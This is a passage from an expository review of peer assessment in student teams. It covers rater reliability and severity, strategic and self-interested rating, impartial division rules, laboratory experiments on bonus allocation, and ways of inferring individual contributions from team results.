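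The fit statistics can even make an accurate rater look worse. If Dev checked Chloe's work and rated her accurately, his high score for her would be the surprising one, and his fit would get worse. A teacher who discarded misfitting raters might throw out the team's only accurate rating of Chloe.

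## Peer ratings in real student teams

Teammates agree only moderately when they rate one another. Differences between the people rated usually account for a fifth to a third of the variance in classroom peer ratings. Averaging several ratings gives a usable ranking of the members of one team, but teammates can agree on a ranking and still be wrong about who did the work. A few researchers have checked ratings against logs of who wrote the code.

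### How far teammates agree

Martin and Locke (2022), in *What Do Peer Evaluations Represent?*, applied the social relations model to 688 ratings from 130 biomedical engineering students in 21 teams. At the end of a semester-long project, the students rated one another from 1 to 5 on four skills: inquiry, knowledge building, problem solving and collaboration. On average, 32% of the variance in ratings came from the person rated, 20% from the rater and 49% from neither (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

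The share due to the person rated ranged from 23% for knowledge building to 39% for problem solving. Martin and Locke suggest that raters agree more about what they can see. Their form described problem solving through visible behaviour, such as using the whiteboard or sitting passively, but described knowledge building by whether someone noticed gaps in their own understanding. If so, raters agree most about what happens in meetings, where they can't see the work Chloe does at night.

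Some of the agreement may also come from a discussion halfway through the semester, when each student stated a self-rating aloud and teammates commented on how accurate it was. All the raters had heard this discussion by the time they filled in the final forms.

Martin and Locke compare their results with three earlier studies of student teams, by Greguras and colleagues (2001), Mayfield and Tombaugh (2019) and Schmidt and colleagues (2021). The table gives the variance shares from all four studies. Its last three columns show the results of the previous section's formulas for a team of five, in which each member has four raters, assuming that target and rater effects are uncorrelated.

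| Study | Person rated | Rater | Neither | Reliability, different raters | Reliability, same team | Same team, severity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Locke | 32% | 20% | 49% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 28% | 35% | 37% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Greguras and colleagues | 26% | 29% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Mayfield and Tombaugh | 22% | 36% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

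If levels and errors follow normal distributions, a reliability of 0.70 means that the averages put two randomly chosen teammates in the right order about 82% of the time. The right order is the one that the average ratings of an unlimited number of similar raters would give, including any misjudgements they share. A reliability of 0.70 is high enough to identify a member who did almost nothing, but it is a weak basis for giving Ana two marks more than Ben.

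### What a correction for severity is worth

Within a team, removing severity would raise Martin and Locke's reliability figure from 0.70 to 0.72 if the teacher knew exactly how severe everyone was. In practice the teacher has to estimate severity from the same twenty ratings, which adds some error back, so the reliability rises only to 0.71. The teacher would still order about 82% of pairs correctly. With the variance shares from the other three studies, the realistic gain is 0.02 or 0.03. Adding a sixth team member, who would give everybody a fifth rating, would raise Martin and Locke's figure to 0.75 without any correction.

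When a team returns all its forms, correcting for severity hardly matters on average, but it can matter for an unusually harsh rater like Dev. With Martin and Locke's figures, a rater in a team of five who is two standard deviations harsher than average gains about 0.4 standard deviations of the members' levels relative to the others. A teacher could catch most such cases by looking at the average rating each student gives.

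Rater severity lowers reliability much more when the people being compared have different raters. Removing its effect in that case would raise reliability from 0.65 to 0.72 with Martin and Locke's figures, and from 0.53 to 0.68 with Mayfield and Tombaugh's. But people with different raters are usually on separate teams, where low ratings could reflect either harsh raters or weak teammates, so the correction can't be estimated from teammates' ratings.

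In *Assessing the reliability of self- and peer rating in student group work*, Zhang, Johnston and Kilic (2008) applied G theory to ratings from two group projects. They found a strong group effect in both, meaning that some groups' ratings were generally higher than others'. The rater effect and the reliability differed between the projects, so a teacher can't safely assume that a reliability figure from one project will hold for the next.

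Ratings across teams show how much severity can matter. For Roberts, Jorm and Nisbet (2024), in *Video-based peer assessment of collaborative teamwork in a large-scale interprofessional learning activity*, 1,218 students from eight health professions worked in 208 teams, each of which made a five-minute video about managing a patient's case. Each student then rated the videos of two other teams. The students were rating a team's joint performance, so the results say nothing about who contributed what within a team, but they do show how students rate people they haven't worked with:

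| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Severity of the individual rater | 43% |
| The rater's particular opinion of a video | 32% |
| Quality of the team's performance | 15% |
| Severity of the rater's profession | 10% |

Roberts and colleagues project a reliability of 0.45 with four raters, 0.71 with twelve and 0.80 with twenty, assuming that each video gets a similar mix of professions. Completely removing differences in severity between raters would raise the reliability with four raters to about 0.65, which would otherwise take nine or ten raters. Each student in this course rated only two videos, so the estimates of severity would have been rough. If each student rated more videos, correcting for severity could replace many extra ratings.

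### When almost everyone gets top marks

Many students give all their teammates high ratings. Faculty Focus, a publication for university teachers, warns that when a rating form has no clear criteria, students avoid negative feedback and say that everybody contributed equally. They probably do this partly out of kindness and partly out of self-interest (discussed in the next section).

Martin and Locke told their students not to give everyone the same rating, but still received few low ratings. They think this instruction may explain why the rater's share of the variance was smaller than in the earlier studies. This is plausible, because a student who gives everyone a 5 does not distinguish between teammates, and those ratings affect only the model's estimate of that student's leniency. If half of a team's raters do this, the gap between the strongest and the weakest member's average shrinks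 to about half of what the other raters reported, and the adjustment to their marks shrinks too.

Uniform ratings also make simple measures of agreement misleading. If all five members of a team give one another 5s, they agree perfectly, but their ratings don't show who did more. Reliability as used here depends on differences between people, so a teacher can't calculate it for such a team.

Clear descriptions of each score don't solve the problem. The CATME form defines a 3 for contribution as completing a fair share of the work with acceptable quality. *Combining GitHub, Chat, and Peer Evaluation Data to Assess Individual Contributions* (Hundhausen, Conrad and colleagues, 2023) reports an average rating of about 4 among 23 teams of computing students who used this scale. Team members can't all do more than their share, though they can all do better work than expected, so the students must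 have been rating quality, or goodwill, at least as much as shares.

Vaughan, Yoxall and Grace (2019), in *Peer assessment of teamwork in group projects*, analysed 527 completed TeamUP peer-rating forms, on which student teachers had rated themselves and their teammates on 40 behaviours from 1 to 7. The median was 1 for 36 of the behaviours. The printed form describes a 1 as unacceptable behaviour and a 7 as mastery, but it is much more likely that the scale was reversed in the data than that the typical student behaved unacceptably. If it was reversed, at least half of the ratings on those 36 behaviours were top marks.

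Vaughan and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.98 for the form's five sections. These figures measure how consistently the answers to different questions go together, not whether two raters would agree about the same person, so they aren't comparable with the 0.70 above. A student who ticks the top box for every teammate who seems nice, and the middle box for everyone else, produces very consistent answers, so a halo effect would raise these figures.

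In Rasch studies of peer assessment, students mostly rate essays or presentations that one person produced. We can learn little from these studies about how severely students rate a teammate whose work they saw only in part and whose mark depends on theirs. Vaughan and colleagues came closest to filling this gap by analysing teammates' ratings, but they used Mokken scaling, a related method that checks whether a set of questions measures one quality without assuming the particular curve that Rasch models use. Their analysis has no term for the rater's severity.

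Some uniform ratings are honest, since some teams share the work fairly equally. Johnston and Miles found that their students clearly differentiated between group members. In the software teams that Hundhausen and colleagues studied, ratings varied more when the members' work was more unequal. The correlation was 0.58 for inequality in *commits* (saved batches of changes to the code) and 0.66 for inequality in completed tasks. At least some of the students were willing to report large differences when they existed.

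### Whether students get better at rating

Wei, Zhou and Ohland (2021), in *Longitudinal Effects of Team-Based Training on Students' Peer Rating Quality*, followed first-year engineering students through two consecutive courses. The students did a rating exercise for practice in each course, rated their teammates four times, and joined new teams for the second course. Depending on the round, the analysis covers between 171 and 272 teams, mostly of four people. This is the share of variance due to the person rated:

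| Round | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 25.0% |

Agreement grew unevenly during each course and dropped again when the students joined new teams. The students seem to have been learning mainly about particular teammates. If they had mainly been learning how to rate, agreement should have started the second course at around 28% instead of 15%. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a new team has to work out how its members give feedback, and that people tend to be lenient towards teammates they don't yet know. Only on the scale for having the necessary knowledge and skills was agreement higher in every round of the second course. The students may have become better raters, or the second course may have made skill easier to see.

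Raters can agree more over time without becoming more accurate. The students saw their results after each round, so those who learned that others thought poorly of them may have changed their behaviour, and the raters may have moved towards a shared opinion.

The timing of ratings matters a lot for grading. If everything except the person's level averages out like independent noise, three raters give a reliability of 0.34 when that level accounts for 15% of the variance in ratings, and 0.58 when it accounts for 32%. Ratings from the first weeks are fine as feedback but too noisy to use in marking. Wei and colleagues suggest that teachers might form new teams halfway through a course to give students more experience of teamwork. This might help students learn, but it would also lose the familiarity that made the later ratings more consistent.

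### Ratings against records of work

A direct test of validity needs a measure of contribution that doesn't come from the teammates, and such measures are hard to find. Martin and Locke planned to compare the peer ratings with those of teaching assistants who had attended the team meetings. The two sets of ratings agreed suspiciously well, and Martin and Locke had to drop the comparison after learning that the assistants had looked at the peer ratings first. They add that even independent observers would have heard the team members' comments and might share their biases.

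Only indirect evidence was available. Students whose teammates rated them highly tended to rate themselves highly too (average correlation 0.35), although the mid-semester discussion may have brought these ratings closer together. Of six personality traits, only conscientiousness clearly predicted higher ratings from teammates, and the effect was small (standardised coefficient 0.17). Extraversion had no clear effect, which is mildly reassuring because an effect would have suggested that teammates were rewarding charm.

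Software projects offer better evidence, because programmers usually store their code on a service such as GitHub, which records who changed what. In 2020, Buffardi compared these records with CATME ratings and course grades for 41 students in ten teams. Only two of the 16 correlations between the records and these more subjective measures were statistically significant, and Buffardi suspected that a halo effect distorted the ratings.

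The sample of 41 students was too small to support much of a conclusion. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant, so a study would miss a true correlation of 0.31 about half the time. Hundhausen, Conrad and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Assessing individual contributions to software engineering projects* with 118 students in 25 teams at three universities, and ten of the 16 correlations were significant. Ratings of contribution correlated at 0.46 with a student's share of the team's commits, at 0.41 with their share of the lines changed and at 0.31 with their share of the completed tasks. Teammates had clear differences to notice, since in 11 of the 25 teams at least one member had contributed no code, and in 14 someone had made more than twice their expected number of commits.

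The 2023 study added the teams' chat messages. Its 23 teams come from the same courses and data, so it isn't independent confirmation. In the table, a "share" is a student's count divided by the average count in their team.

| Record | Correlation with contribution rating | Correlation with interaction rating |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Share of lines changed | 0.47 | 0.35 |
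| Share of completed tasks | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Share of chat messages | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of words in chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Raw counts did slightly worse than shares, with correlations between 0.27 (lines changed) and 0.45 (commits and completed tasks) for the contribution rating.

The correlation of 0.50 probably understates how well the ratings track the records within a team. Teams' average contribution ratings had a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.6 for individual students' ratings, so more than half of the variance in the students' ratings was between teams. Shares average 1 in every team, so they can't predict any of that variance, whether it came from leniency or from real quality. Removing it gives a within-team correlation somewhere above 0.7. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it suggests that teammates had a fairly good idea of who was committing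 code.

Hundhausen and colleagues go further and conclude that students' performance, not their reputation, strongly influences how teammates rate them. The correlations don't establish this. Students can look up the commit log, and the 2022 paper raises the question of whether they rely on it when they rate each other. If they do, the log and the ratings agree partly because the ratings draw on the log. Active students may also acquire a good reputation that affects every rating they receive.

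The second column of the table gives some reason to suspect this. The interaction scale covers listening to teammates, sharing information and taking feedback well, yet it correlated with the share of commits almost as strongly as the contribution scale did. The two scales correlated with each other at 0.89 in the 2023 study and 0.92 in the 2022 study. Lenient teams inflate these figures by giving high ratings on both scales, and good contributors may really be more pleasant to work with. Still, a teacher would learn very little from the second score beyond what the first provided.

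### Why counts are imperfect too

Logs are an imperfect measure of contribution, so peer ratings shouldn't be judged solely by how well they match them. A single commit can fix a typing error or make the whole program work. Counting lines of code is no better, since a student who deletes 200 redundant lines may have contributed more than the one who wrote them. In the 2023 study, students in one university's courses changed between two and seven times as many lines as those at the other, with similar numbers of commits, probably in part because their projects started from different code.

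The counts also depend on what is left out. Hundhausen and colleagues ignored commits that set up a project with existing code, as well as automatically generated files. Otherwise, the student who uploaded those files would have appeared to contribute the most. They counted only code that reached the final version of the program, which is reasonable for measuring contribution but not effort.

Completed tasks have a different weakness. The researchers credited them to whoever the team had listed as responsible, and a team can list somebody who did none of the work. Chat records cover only the official channel, while students also talked on Discord, on Zoom and in private messages. Neither kind of record captures the person who runs the meetings, settles an argument about the design or explains the code to a teammate who is stuck. (Students who know that their marks depend on the counts can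 also split one commit into ten.)

A perfect log would show only who did what, but contribution also depends on what teammates would have done without that person. If Ana writes half the code but Ben could easily have written it, she may have contributed less than Dev, whose one-line change stopped the program from deleting users' data. When ratings disagree with counts from the log, the raters may be biased, or they may know something the log doesn't record.

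In *Assessing Teamwork Dynamics in Software Development Projects*, Berrezueta-Guzman, Parmacli and colleagues (2025) asked students in 23 groups to estimate their *own* share of the work, then compared each estimate with the student's share of the group's GitLab commits. The average gap in a group ranged from 8 to 23 percentage points. Groups with larger gaps tended to get lower project grades (a correlation of −0.83), and the researchers conclude that accurate self-assessment goes with better teamwork.

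A simpler possibility is that many groups just reported equal shares. If all five members of a group say they did 20% of the work but one made all the commits, that student's estimate is off by 80 points and the others' by 20 each, for an average gap of 32. The average gap is 24 if two members split the commits equally, 16 if three do, and 8 if four do. Of the 115 group averages that Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues published, 22 are exactly 8, 16, 24 or 32. Other combinations can produce these numbers, but it looks as though equal reporting was common. The gap would then mostly measure how unevenly the group made its commits, and the correlation would mean that groups with one or two committers got worse grades.

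The students who claimed 20% without making any commits weren't necessarily wrong, either. Nine of the 22 values come from an assignment built around a written specification, which a team of five can write together and have one member upload.

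## Raters with something to gain: theory and laboratory experiments

Students who rate their teammates usually have a stake in the result, because the ratings they give can change their own marks. Rater models treat an unusual rating as harshness or noise, but a student may also give a low rating to raise their own mark. Economists have designed rules that remove this incentive and have tested several in laboratories.

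### Harshness that pays

In the first example, Dev's harshness raised his own mark from 60 to 67.2, because each point he took off a teammate lowered the team's average but not his own. Someone who rated teammates low to raise his own mark could give the same ratings as someone who was simply harsh, and a rater model would then estimate the same severity for both.

If Dev is equally harsh to everyone, his motive hardly matters, because the model removes the harshness either way. The social relations model even removes the incentive. Its formula for Dev's target effect includes the average rating he gives, but that term exactly cancels the effect of his ratings on the team's average. If everyone returns a complete form, his target effect is therefore −1 whatever he writes about the others. A teacher who moved marks up or down in proportion to the target effects would give him no reason to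 mark everyone down. (If Ben's form is missing, the terms no longer cancel exactly.)

Targeted harshness is harder to remove. Suppose Dev rates Ben and Chloe as the others do but gives Ana a 5 instead of an 8. The multiplier raises Dev's mark from 60 to 62.2 and lowers Ana's from 80 to 72.6. The social relations model attributes only part of the low rating to Dev, giving him a rater effect of −0.75, and cuts Ana's target effect from 1 to 0.25. Dev gains no points under this model, but he would still benefit if he and Ana were competing for one prize. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether he attacked a rival or noticed something the others missed.

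A strategic rater's severity also depends on what he stands to gain. Dev has no reason to be harsh to a fictional student whose score can't affect his own, so a correction based on his ratings of anchor work would be too small.

Experiments surveyed in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) show that people do distort their ratings when they compete for a prize with those they rate. Huang and colleagues found that employees marked down coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. In a laboratory task by Carpenter and colleagues, people prepared letters for posting and then assessed one another's output. When a bonus depended on the assessments, they undercounted their rivals' letters, but they relied more on lowering the quality ratings, which are harder to check.

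Strategic raters aren't always good at manipulating results. When Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged participants to manipulate a ranking, many simply reversed their honest order. This didn't help them, and it could hurt participants near the bottom by lifting their closest competitors. Some strategic ratings will therefore look like random error.

### Dividing a dollar without judging yourself

One remedy is to make each member's reward independent of what that member reports. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, studied how far this can go. In their model, a group has to split a fixed sum, and each member reports only how the *other* members' shares should compare, for example that Jack deserves twice as much as Kim. They wanted a rule with three properties:

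- *Impartial*: no member's report affects that member's own share.
- *Exact*: the shares always add up to the whole sum.
- *Consensual*: if some division agrees with every report, the rule chooses that division.

For four or more members, they constructed many such rules. For three members, they proved that none exists.

Suppose Iris, Jack and Kim deserve 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Whatever Jack and Kim report, there is one report Iris could make that would be consistent with both of theirs. If she made it, a consensual rule would have to pay her the share that their reports imply. An impartial rule must then pay her the same amount whatever she actually reports. This settles her share completely:

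Iris's share = 1 ÷ (1 + Jack's share relative to hers, according to Kim + Kim's share relative to hers, according to Jack)

If everyone is honest, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. The same argument determines Jack's and Kim's shares, so only one rule is both impartial and consensual. That rule isn't exact. If Kim says that Jack did twice as much as Iris, Iris gets 0.30, Jack gets 0.50 and Kim still gets 0.167. The total is 0.967, so about 3% of the money is left over. Larger disagreements leave more unpaid. If Kim says Iris did five times as much as Jack, Iris says Jack did five times as much as Kim, and Jack says Kim did five times as much as Iris, the rule pays out less than half.

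With four members, at least two outsiders compare every pair, which makes exact rules possible. De Clippel and colleagues split the money into as many equal parts as there are members and assign one part to each member. For Iris's part, the rule ignores her report, uses the other reports to pay the other members shares that never add up to more than that part, and gives her whatever is left. Her report can't change the remainder, and if all the reports agree, the remainder is exactly what she deserves. In a team of three, ignoring Iris's report would leave nobody who had compared Jack with Kim. According to Olckers and Walsh, the fair-division website Spliddit uses this method to divide credit for joint projects.

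### What a team of three can give up

A team of three has to give up one of the properties. A teacher can easily give up exactness, since marks don't have to add up to a fixed sum. But teammates who honestly disagree would then lose marks, which gives them a strong reason to agree on their answers before they fill in their forms. De Clippel and colleagues note that rules of this kind reward consensus. This is a drawback for measurement, because raters who have coordinated no longer provide independent evidence.

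Giving up consensuality leads to a simpler rule. Each member divides the whole sum between the other two, and the rule averages the three divisions:

| | Iris | Jack | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris's division | – | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Jack's division | 0.750 | – | 0.250 |
| Kim's division | 0.600 | 0.400 | – |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.356 | 0.194 |
| True share | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Nobody can directly gain by lying, and the order is right, but the shares are closer together than they should be. Duzhin's point-division example has the same error.

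For three people, no other exact and impartial rule has a smaller worst-case error than the average in the table. Knoblauch (2008) proved in *Three-agent Peer Evaluation* that every such rule must sometimes miss a member's consensual share by at least a third of the total. She also gave a rule that never misses by more, which is algebraically equivalent to the average in the table. The error reaches a third when, for example, one person did everything and receives only two thirds. The problem shrinks as teams grow. In a team of ten, a sole contributor would receive 90%.

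The limit also depends on members reporting ratios. If they report differences in points, as the social relations model assumes, a rule for three people can have all three properties, but its shares can be negative. Suppose Kim says that Iris deserves 0.8 less than Jack, and Jack says that Iris deserves 0.8 less than Kim. Iris's share is then (1 − 0.8 − 0.8)/3 = −0.2. Negative shares are a serious problem when dividing money, but not when adjusting marks, where deductions are normal.

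The remaining option is to give up impartiality and let members claim a share for themselves. How much damage this does depends on how greedy people are, which we can't learn from theory.

### Experiments with real money

Dong, Falvey and Luckraz (2016), in *Fair share and social efficiency*, tested the averaging approach in a laboratory. Players chose how much to contribute to a common pool, saw what everyone else had contributed, then each assigned shares of the pool to the other players. A player's assignments could not affect their own share. Most players rewarded the others in proportion to their contributions, and 80% contributed everything they had.

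This is a strong result, because selfish players have no reason to divide the pool fairly. A mild preference for fairness seems to be enough to make them do so, since they have no reason to divide it unfairly either.

Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025), in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, compared this method with the alternatives. They put 200 business students into 50 groups, each with three employees and a manager, and kept the groups together for eight rounds. In each round, every employee received 40 points and chose how many to spend on effort. Each point spent added two points to the group's output; the manager kept 0.5 of these and the other 1.5 went into a bonus pool. The employees saw each other's effort, but the manager saw only the total output.

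Each employee then privately proposed how to divide the pool. Employees could propose a bonus for themselves in only half of the groups. Separately, some groups used a formula that paid each employee the average of the three proposals, while in others the manager read the proposals and decided freely.

Whether an employee gains by slacking depends on how the pool is divided. If all three employees spend their 40 points, the pool is 180 and each gets 60. If one spends nothing and the group splits the pool equally, that employee keeps the original 40 points and also gets a third of the remaining pool of 120, for a total of 80. If the other two divide the pool honestly, the slacker gets no bonus and ends up with only 40.

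A fair bonus here is 1.5 points per point of effort. The table gives averages per employee and round. The error in proposals is the average distance between a proposed bonus and the fair one, corrected for the one person whom self-excluding proposals leave out.

| Proposals | Who decides | Effort (out of 40) | Error in proposals | Error in final bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include oneself | Formula | 19.6 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
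| Exclude oneself | Formula | 27.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Include oneself | Manager | 19.7 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Exclude oneself | Manager | 19.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

When employees could include themselves, 59% of their proposals gave the proposer more than a fair bonus and 9% gave the proposer less. Of the 600 proposals, 74 claimed the entire pool. (AI models can also favour their own work when rating, though usually with no reward at stake.) The final bonuses under the formula were more accurate than the proposals, because greedy claims partly cancel out when everyone makes them. But this also moves the bonuses towards an equal split, which lets employees gain by slacking.

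When employees excluded themselves, the errors in proposals fell by about two thirds under the formula and by about half when the manager decided. The compression from averaging added only 0.8 points to the average error in bonuses under the formula. Effort was about the same in all four versions in the first round. It then rose only in the version where employees excluded themselves and the formula decided. By the last round, 56% of employees in that version spent more than 30 points, compared with 14% to 18% in the others.

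Removing the incentive didn't make everyone accurate, though. Only 53% of self-excluding proposals were within two points of the fair bonuses on average, compared with 35% of self-including ones. The groups stayed together for eight rounds, so some employees may have been rewarding or punishing earlier behaviour.

The managers mostly made the bonuses less accurate. If they had averaged the self-excluding proposals, the average error in bonuses would have been 6.0 points instead of 11.3. They tended to give too much to employees who had done little and too little to those who had done a lot. Grieder and Schuhmacher think this happened because self-excluding proposals are hard to combine. Even honest proposals seem to conflict, as the divisions by Iris, Jack and Kim do.

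A manager could undo the compression. Iris reports that Jack did twice as much as Kim, and Jack reports that Iris did three times as much as Kim, so the true shares must be 3:2:1. But this would bring back the reason to lie. Iris can't gain by lying under the simple average, but if she expected the manager to do this calculation, she could raise her share from 0.5 to 0.6 by reporting that Jack did only as much as Kim.

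Each version had only 12 or 13 groups. The effect of self-exclusion under the formula is fairly clear (p = 0.009), but the evidence that it works less well when managers decide is weaker (p = 0.041, one-tailed). Employees' effort was also lower than the contributions of Dong and colleagues' players, perhaps because those players could see each other's proposals, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

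### Collusion and careless ratings

An impartial rule stops individuals from gaining by lying, but it doesn't stop pairs from gaining by colluding. Suppose Iris and Jack agree to give each other everything, while Kim stays honest. Averaging gives Iris 0.533, Jack 0.467 and Kim nothing. Neither Iris nor Jack could have gained this by acting alone. Olckers and Walsh think preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible. They also note that raters often favour friends and relatives, whereas most of the theory assumes that people care only about their own prize.

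Another weakness of impartial rules is indifference. If Kim's report can't affect her share, she loses nothing by filling in the form at random. Checking who did what takes work, and she gets no reward for it under an impartial rule.

A teacher who knew the truth could reward accurate ratings, but then the teacher wouldn't need the ratings. *Peer prediction* gets around this by rewarding each rater for agreeing with other raters. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, designed a version for teams of four or more. Each member's share has two parts:

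share = average of the scaled ratings received + weight × truth-telling score

The scaling gives every rater the same total, as in WebPA, so nobody gains by rating all the others low. The truth-telling score is new. When Ana gives Chloe a 7 out of 10, the method treats this as a prediction that another teammate will also give Chloe a 7. It assigns a probability of 2/11 to a 7 and 1/11 to each of the other nine ratings. It then compares this prediction with one other teammate's rating of Chloe and scores it with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives people the highest expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. Ana scores 0.256 if the two ratings match and 0.074 if they don't. Finally, the method subtracts an average of other raters' scores, so that the scores add up to zero and the team still receives exactly the full reward.

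This rule rewards honest ratings if the teammates were strangers before the project. Ana then knows nothing about Chloe except what she saw, so her own impression is her best guess at what somebody else saw. But in most student teams, people hear things about each other. If everyone has heard that Chloe missed a deadline, Ana may expect the others to base their ratings on that, and she will score better by matching the rumour than by reporting what she saw.

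The score also ignores how close two ratings are, so a 9 earns as little as a 1 when the other rater gives a 10, although Carvalho and Larson describe a variant that gives credit for near misses. In their worked example, four honest agents share 100 points, and the scores cause two of them to lose about three points each and the other two to gain about three each. Some of this is luck, because each score depends on which other rater the method picks. Comparing each rating with several others would make the method fairer.

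Coordination is the most serious problem. If the whole team agrees to write 10 for everyone, all the ratings match. A member who breaks the agreement and rates honestly will match less often and lose money, so the scheme enforces the agreement. The team as a whole can't gain from this, because the total reward is fixed, but the ratings no longer show who did the work.

Giving more weight to the truth-telling score deters pairs from trading high ratings. Carvalho and Larson simulated 100 agents who shared a reward of 100, two of whom always gave each other the top rating. The pair gained on average when the weight was 10, roughly broke even at 25 and lost at 50. But at 50, about six agents received negative shares even when everyone was honest. On a ten-point scale, the weight that guarantees protection against pairs is 1,331 times the largest weight that guarantees no negative shares, so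 no single weight guarantees both. These guarantees cover the worst case, and the simulations suggest that the conflict is milder in practice.

### When nobody can see the effort

Employees in Grieder and Schuhmacher's experiment saw an exact number for each colleague's effort, and the team's output was twice the sum of those numbers. Effort, contribution and a fair share of the credit were therefore proportional to each other, so nobody had to decide which of them to rate. This is useful for studying incentives, because any error in a rating must be either an arithmetic mistake or a choice, but it leaves out most of what makes rating a real teammate difficult.

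The disagreement over what to reward returns when some players start with more money than others, a small step towards real teams. In Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality*, players with unequal starting money divided a pool among the others as before, and the method still raised contributions compared with equal sharing. However, rich players put more weight on how much people had contributed, while poor players put more weight on the fraction of their money that people had given. Players favoured the standard that made people like themselves look better, even though all the figures were visible and nobody could affect their own share. Students with unequal ability or free time might disagree in the same way about whether to reward results or effort.

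Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, deliberately made contributions hard to compare. More than 600 people took part in teams of three. Each member earned points by outperforming a different group of people, and the team's profit didn't rise linearly with its points. The teams divided the profit under several rules. Averaging proposals that included the proposer's own share did badly on fairness, because people inflated their own claims and those who tried to be fair lost out. The impartial rule for three came closer to what participants considered fair, although it sometimes wasted money. A rule that let people claim a share for themselves but paid the greediest claims last also came closer.

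This suggests that controlling self-interest still helps when contributions are unclear. But Gantner and Kerschbamer compared the results with participants' own opinions about fair shares, so agreement with those opinions doesn't show who contributed what. In a real team, people may also have little evidence for these opinions. An impartial rule would give Chloe's teammates no reason to underrate her on purpose, but they would still underrate her if they didn't know that she worked at night.

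## Inferring individuals from team results alone

A team's result reflects even work that nobody saw. If the chapters Chloe wrote at night improved the report, they raised its mark, whatever her teammates think of her, and dishonest ratings can't change that. Economists and psychometricians have therefore tried to estimate each person's contribution from team results instead of ratings. This works only if people work in several teams or also take a test alone, and whether it works also depends on how their work combines.

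### Solving for the members

Suppose Amir, Bea and Carl always work together and their project scores 12. If their contributions add up, we know only that the total is 12. The individual contributions could be 6, 4 and 2, or 4, 4 and 4, or 12, 0 and 0. A hundred more projects by the same trio would only make our estimate of the total more precise.

Now suppose they work in pairs. Amir and Bea score 10, Amir and Carl score 8, and Bea and Carl score 6. The scores add up to 24. Each person is in two pairs, so this is twice the total of their individual levels, and that total is 12. Amir's level is the total minus Bea and Carl's score, 12 − 6 = 6. In the same way, Bea's is 4 and Carl's is 2.

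In general, each result gives one equation, in which the levels of the people who took part add up to the score. Team membership has to vary enough for these equations to have a single solution. As with ratings from unconnected teams, if some change to people's levels leaves every total the same, more results from the same teams won't determine those levels.

Having as many results as people is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a firm has two planning agents and two coding agents and tries all four pairs of one planner and one coder, which gives four results for four unknown levels. Adding a point to both planners and taking a point from both coders leaves all four totals unchanged, so the firm can compare planners with each other and coders with each other, but not planners with coders. The fourth result also shows whether the levels add up. A result from a team of two coders would let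 the firm compare planners with coders, if such a team could do the job.

Real results also contain luck. If luck gives each pair's score a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap between Amir and Bea has a standard deviation of 1.4, because it is Amir and Carl's score minus Bea and Carl's score. Amir's true lead is 2, so Bea's estimate would be higher than Amir's about 8% of the time.

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, applied the idea to teams that chose their own members. He followed economists across papers with different coauthors, and inventors across patents with different collaborators. When contributions are additive, his method is a regression of output on who took part. It also estimates how much of the variation in output comes from differences between people and how much from *sorting*, the tendency of strong people to work together. Self-chosen teams provide less reliable evidence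 than a planned rotation. If Amir joins only projects that would have succeeded without him, the regression will attribute their success to him.

### When the work doesn't add up

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' work combines. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) gives examples of three of his types. In a tug of war, the members' efforts add up. On an assembly line, the weakest member sets the pace. A research team trying to prove a theorem needs only one member to find the proof.

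The table shows what pairs drawn from the same three people, with levels 6, 4 and 2, would score under each rule. It also shows the levels we would calculate if we wrongly assumed that a pair's score is always the sum of its members' levels.

| What sets the result | Amir and Bea | Amir and Carl | Bea and Carl | Additive solution | What the scores determine under the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
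| The sum | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6, 4, 2 | All three levels |
| The weakest member | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 0 | Carl is at 2; one of the others is at 4, and the other at 4 or more |
| The strongest member | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 2 | Amir is at 6; one of the others is at 4, and the other at 4 or less |

When the weakest member sets the result, the additive solution rates Amir and Bea as equal and Carl as worthless. It still reproduces all three scores exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule is right. Even someone who knew the true rule couldn't tell which of Amir and Bea was better, because neither worked in a pair where being better than 4 would have mattered.

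A result from the whole trio would reveal the error. The additive solutions predict trio scores of 12, 4 and 8, while the true scores would be 12, 2 and 6. People rarely work in all the combinations we would like, but someone running a team of AI agents can create the missing combinations by removing or replacing an agent and rerunning the task.

The rule also determines how much a member of known level adds to a team. If the strongest member sets the result, Bea adds nothing to a team that includes Amir, even though her level is 4. If the weakest member sets it, Amir and Bea do better without Carl.

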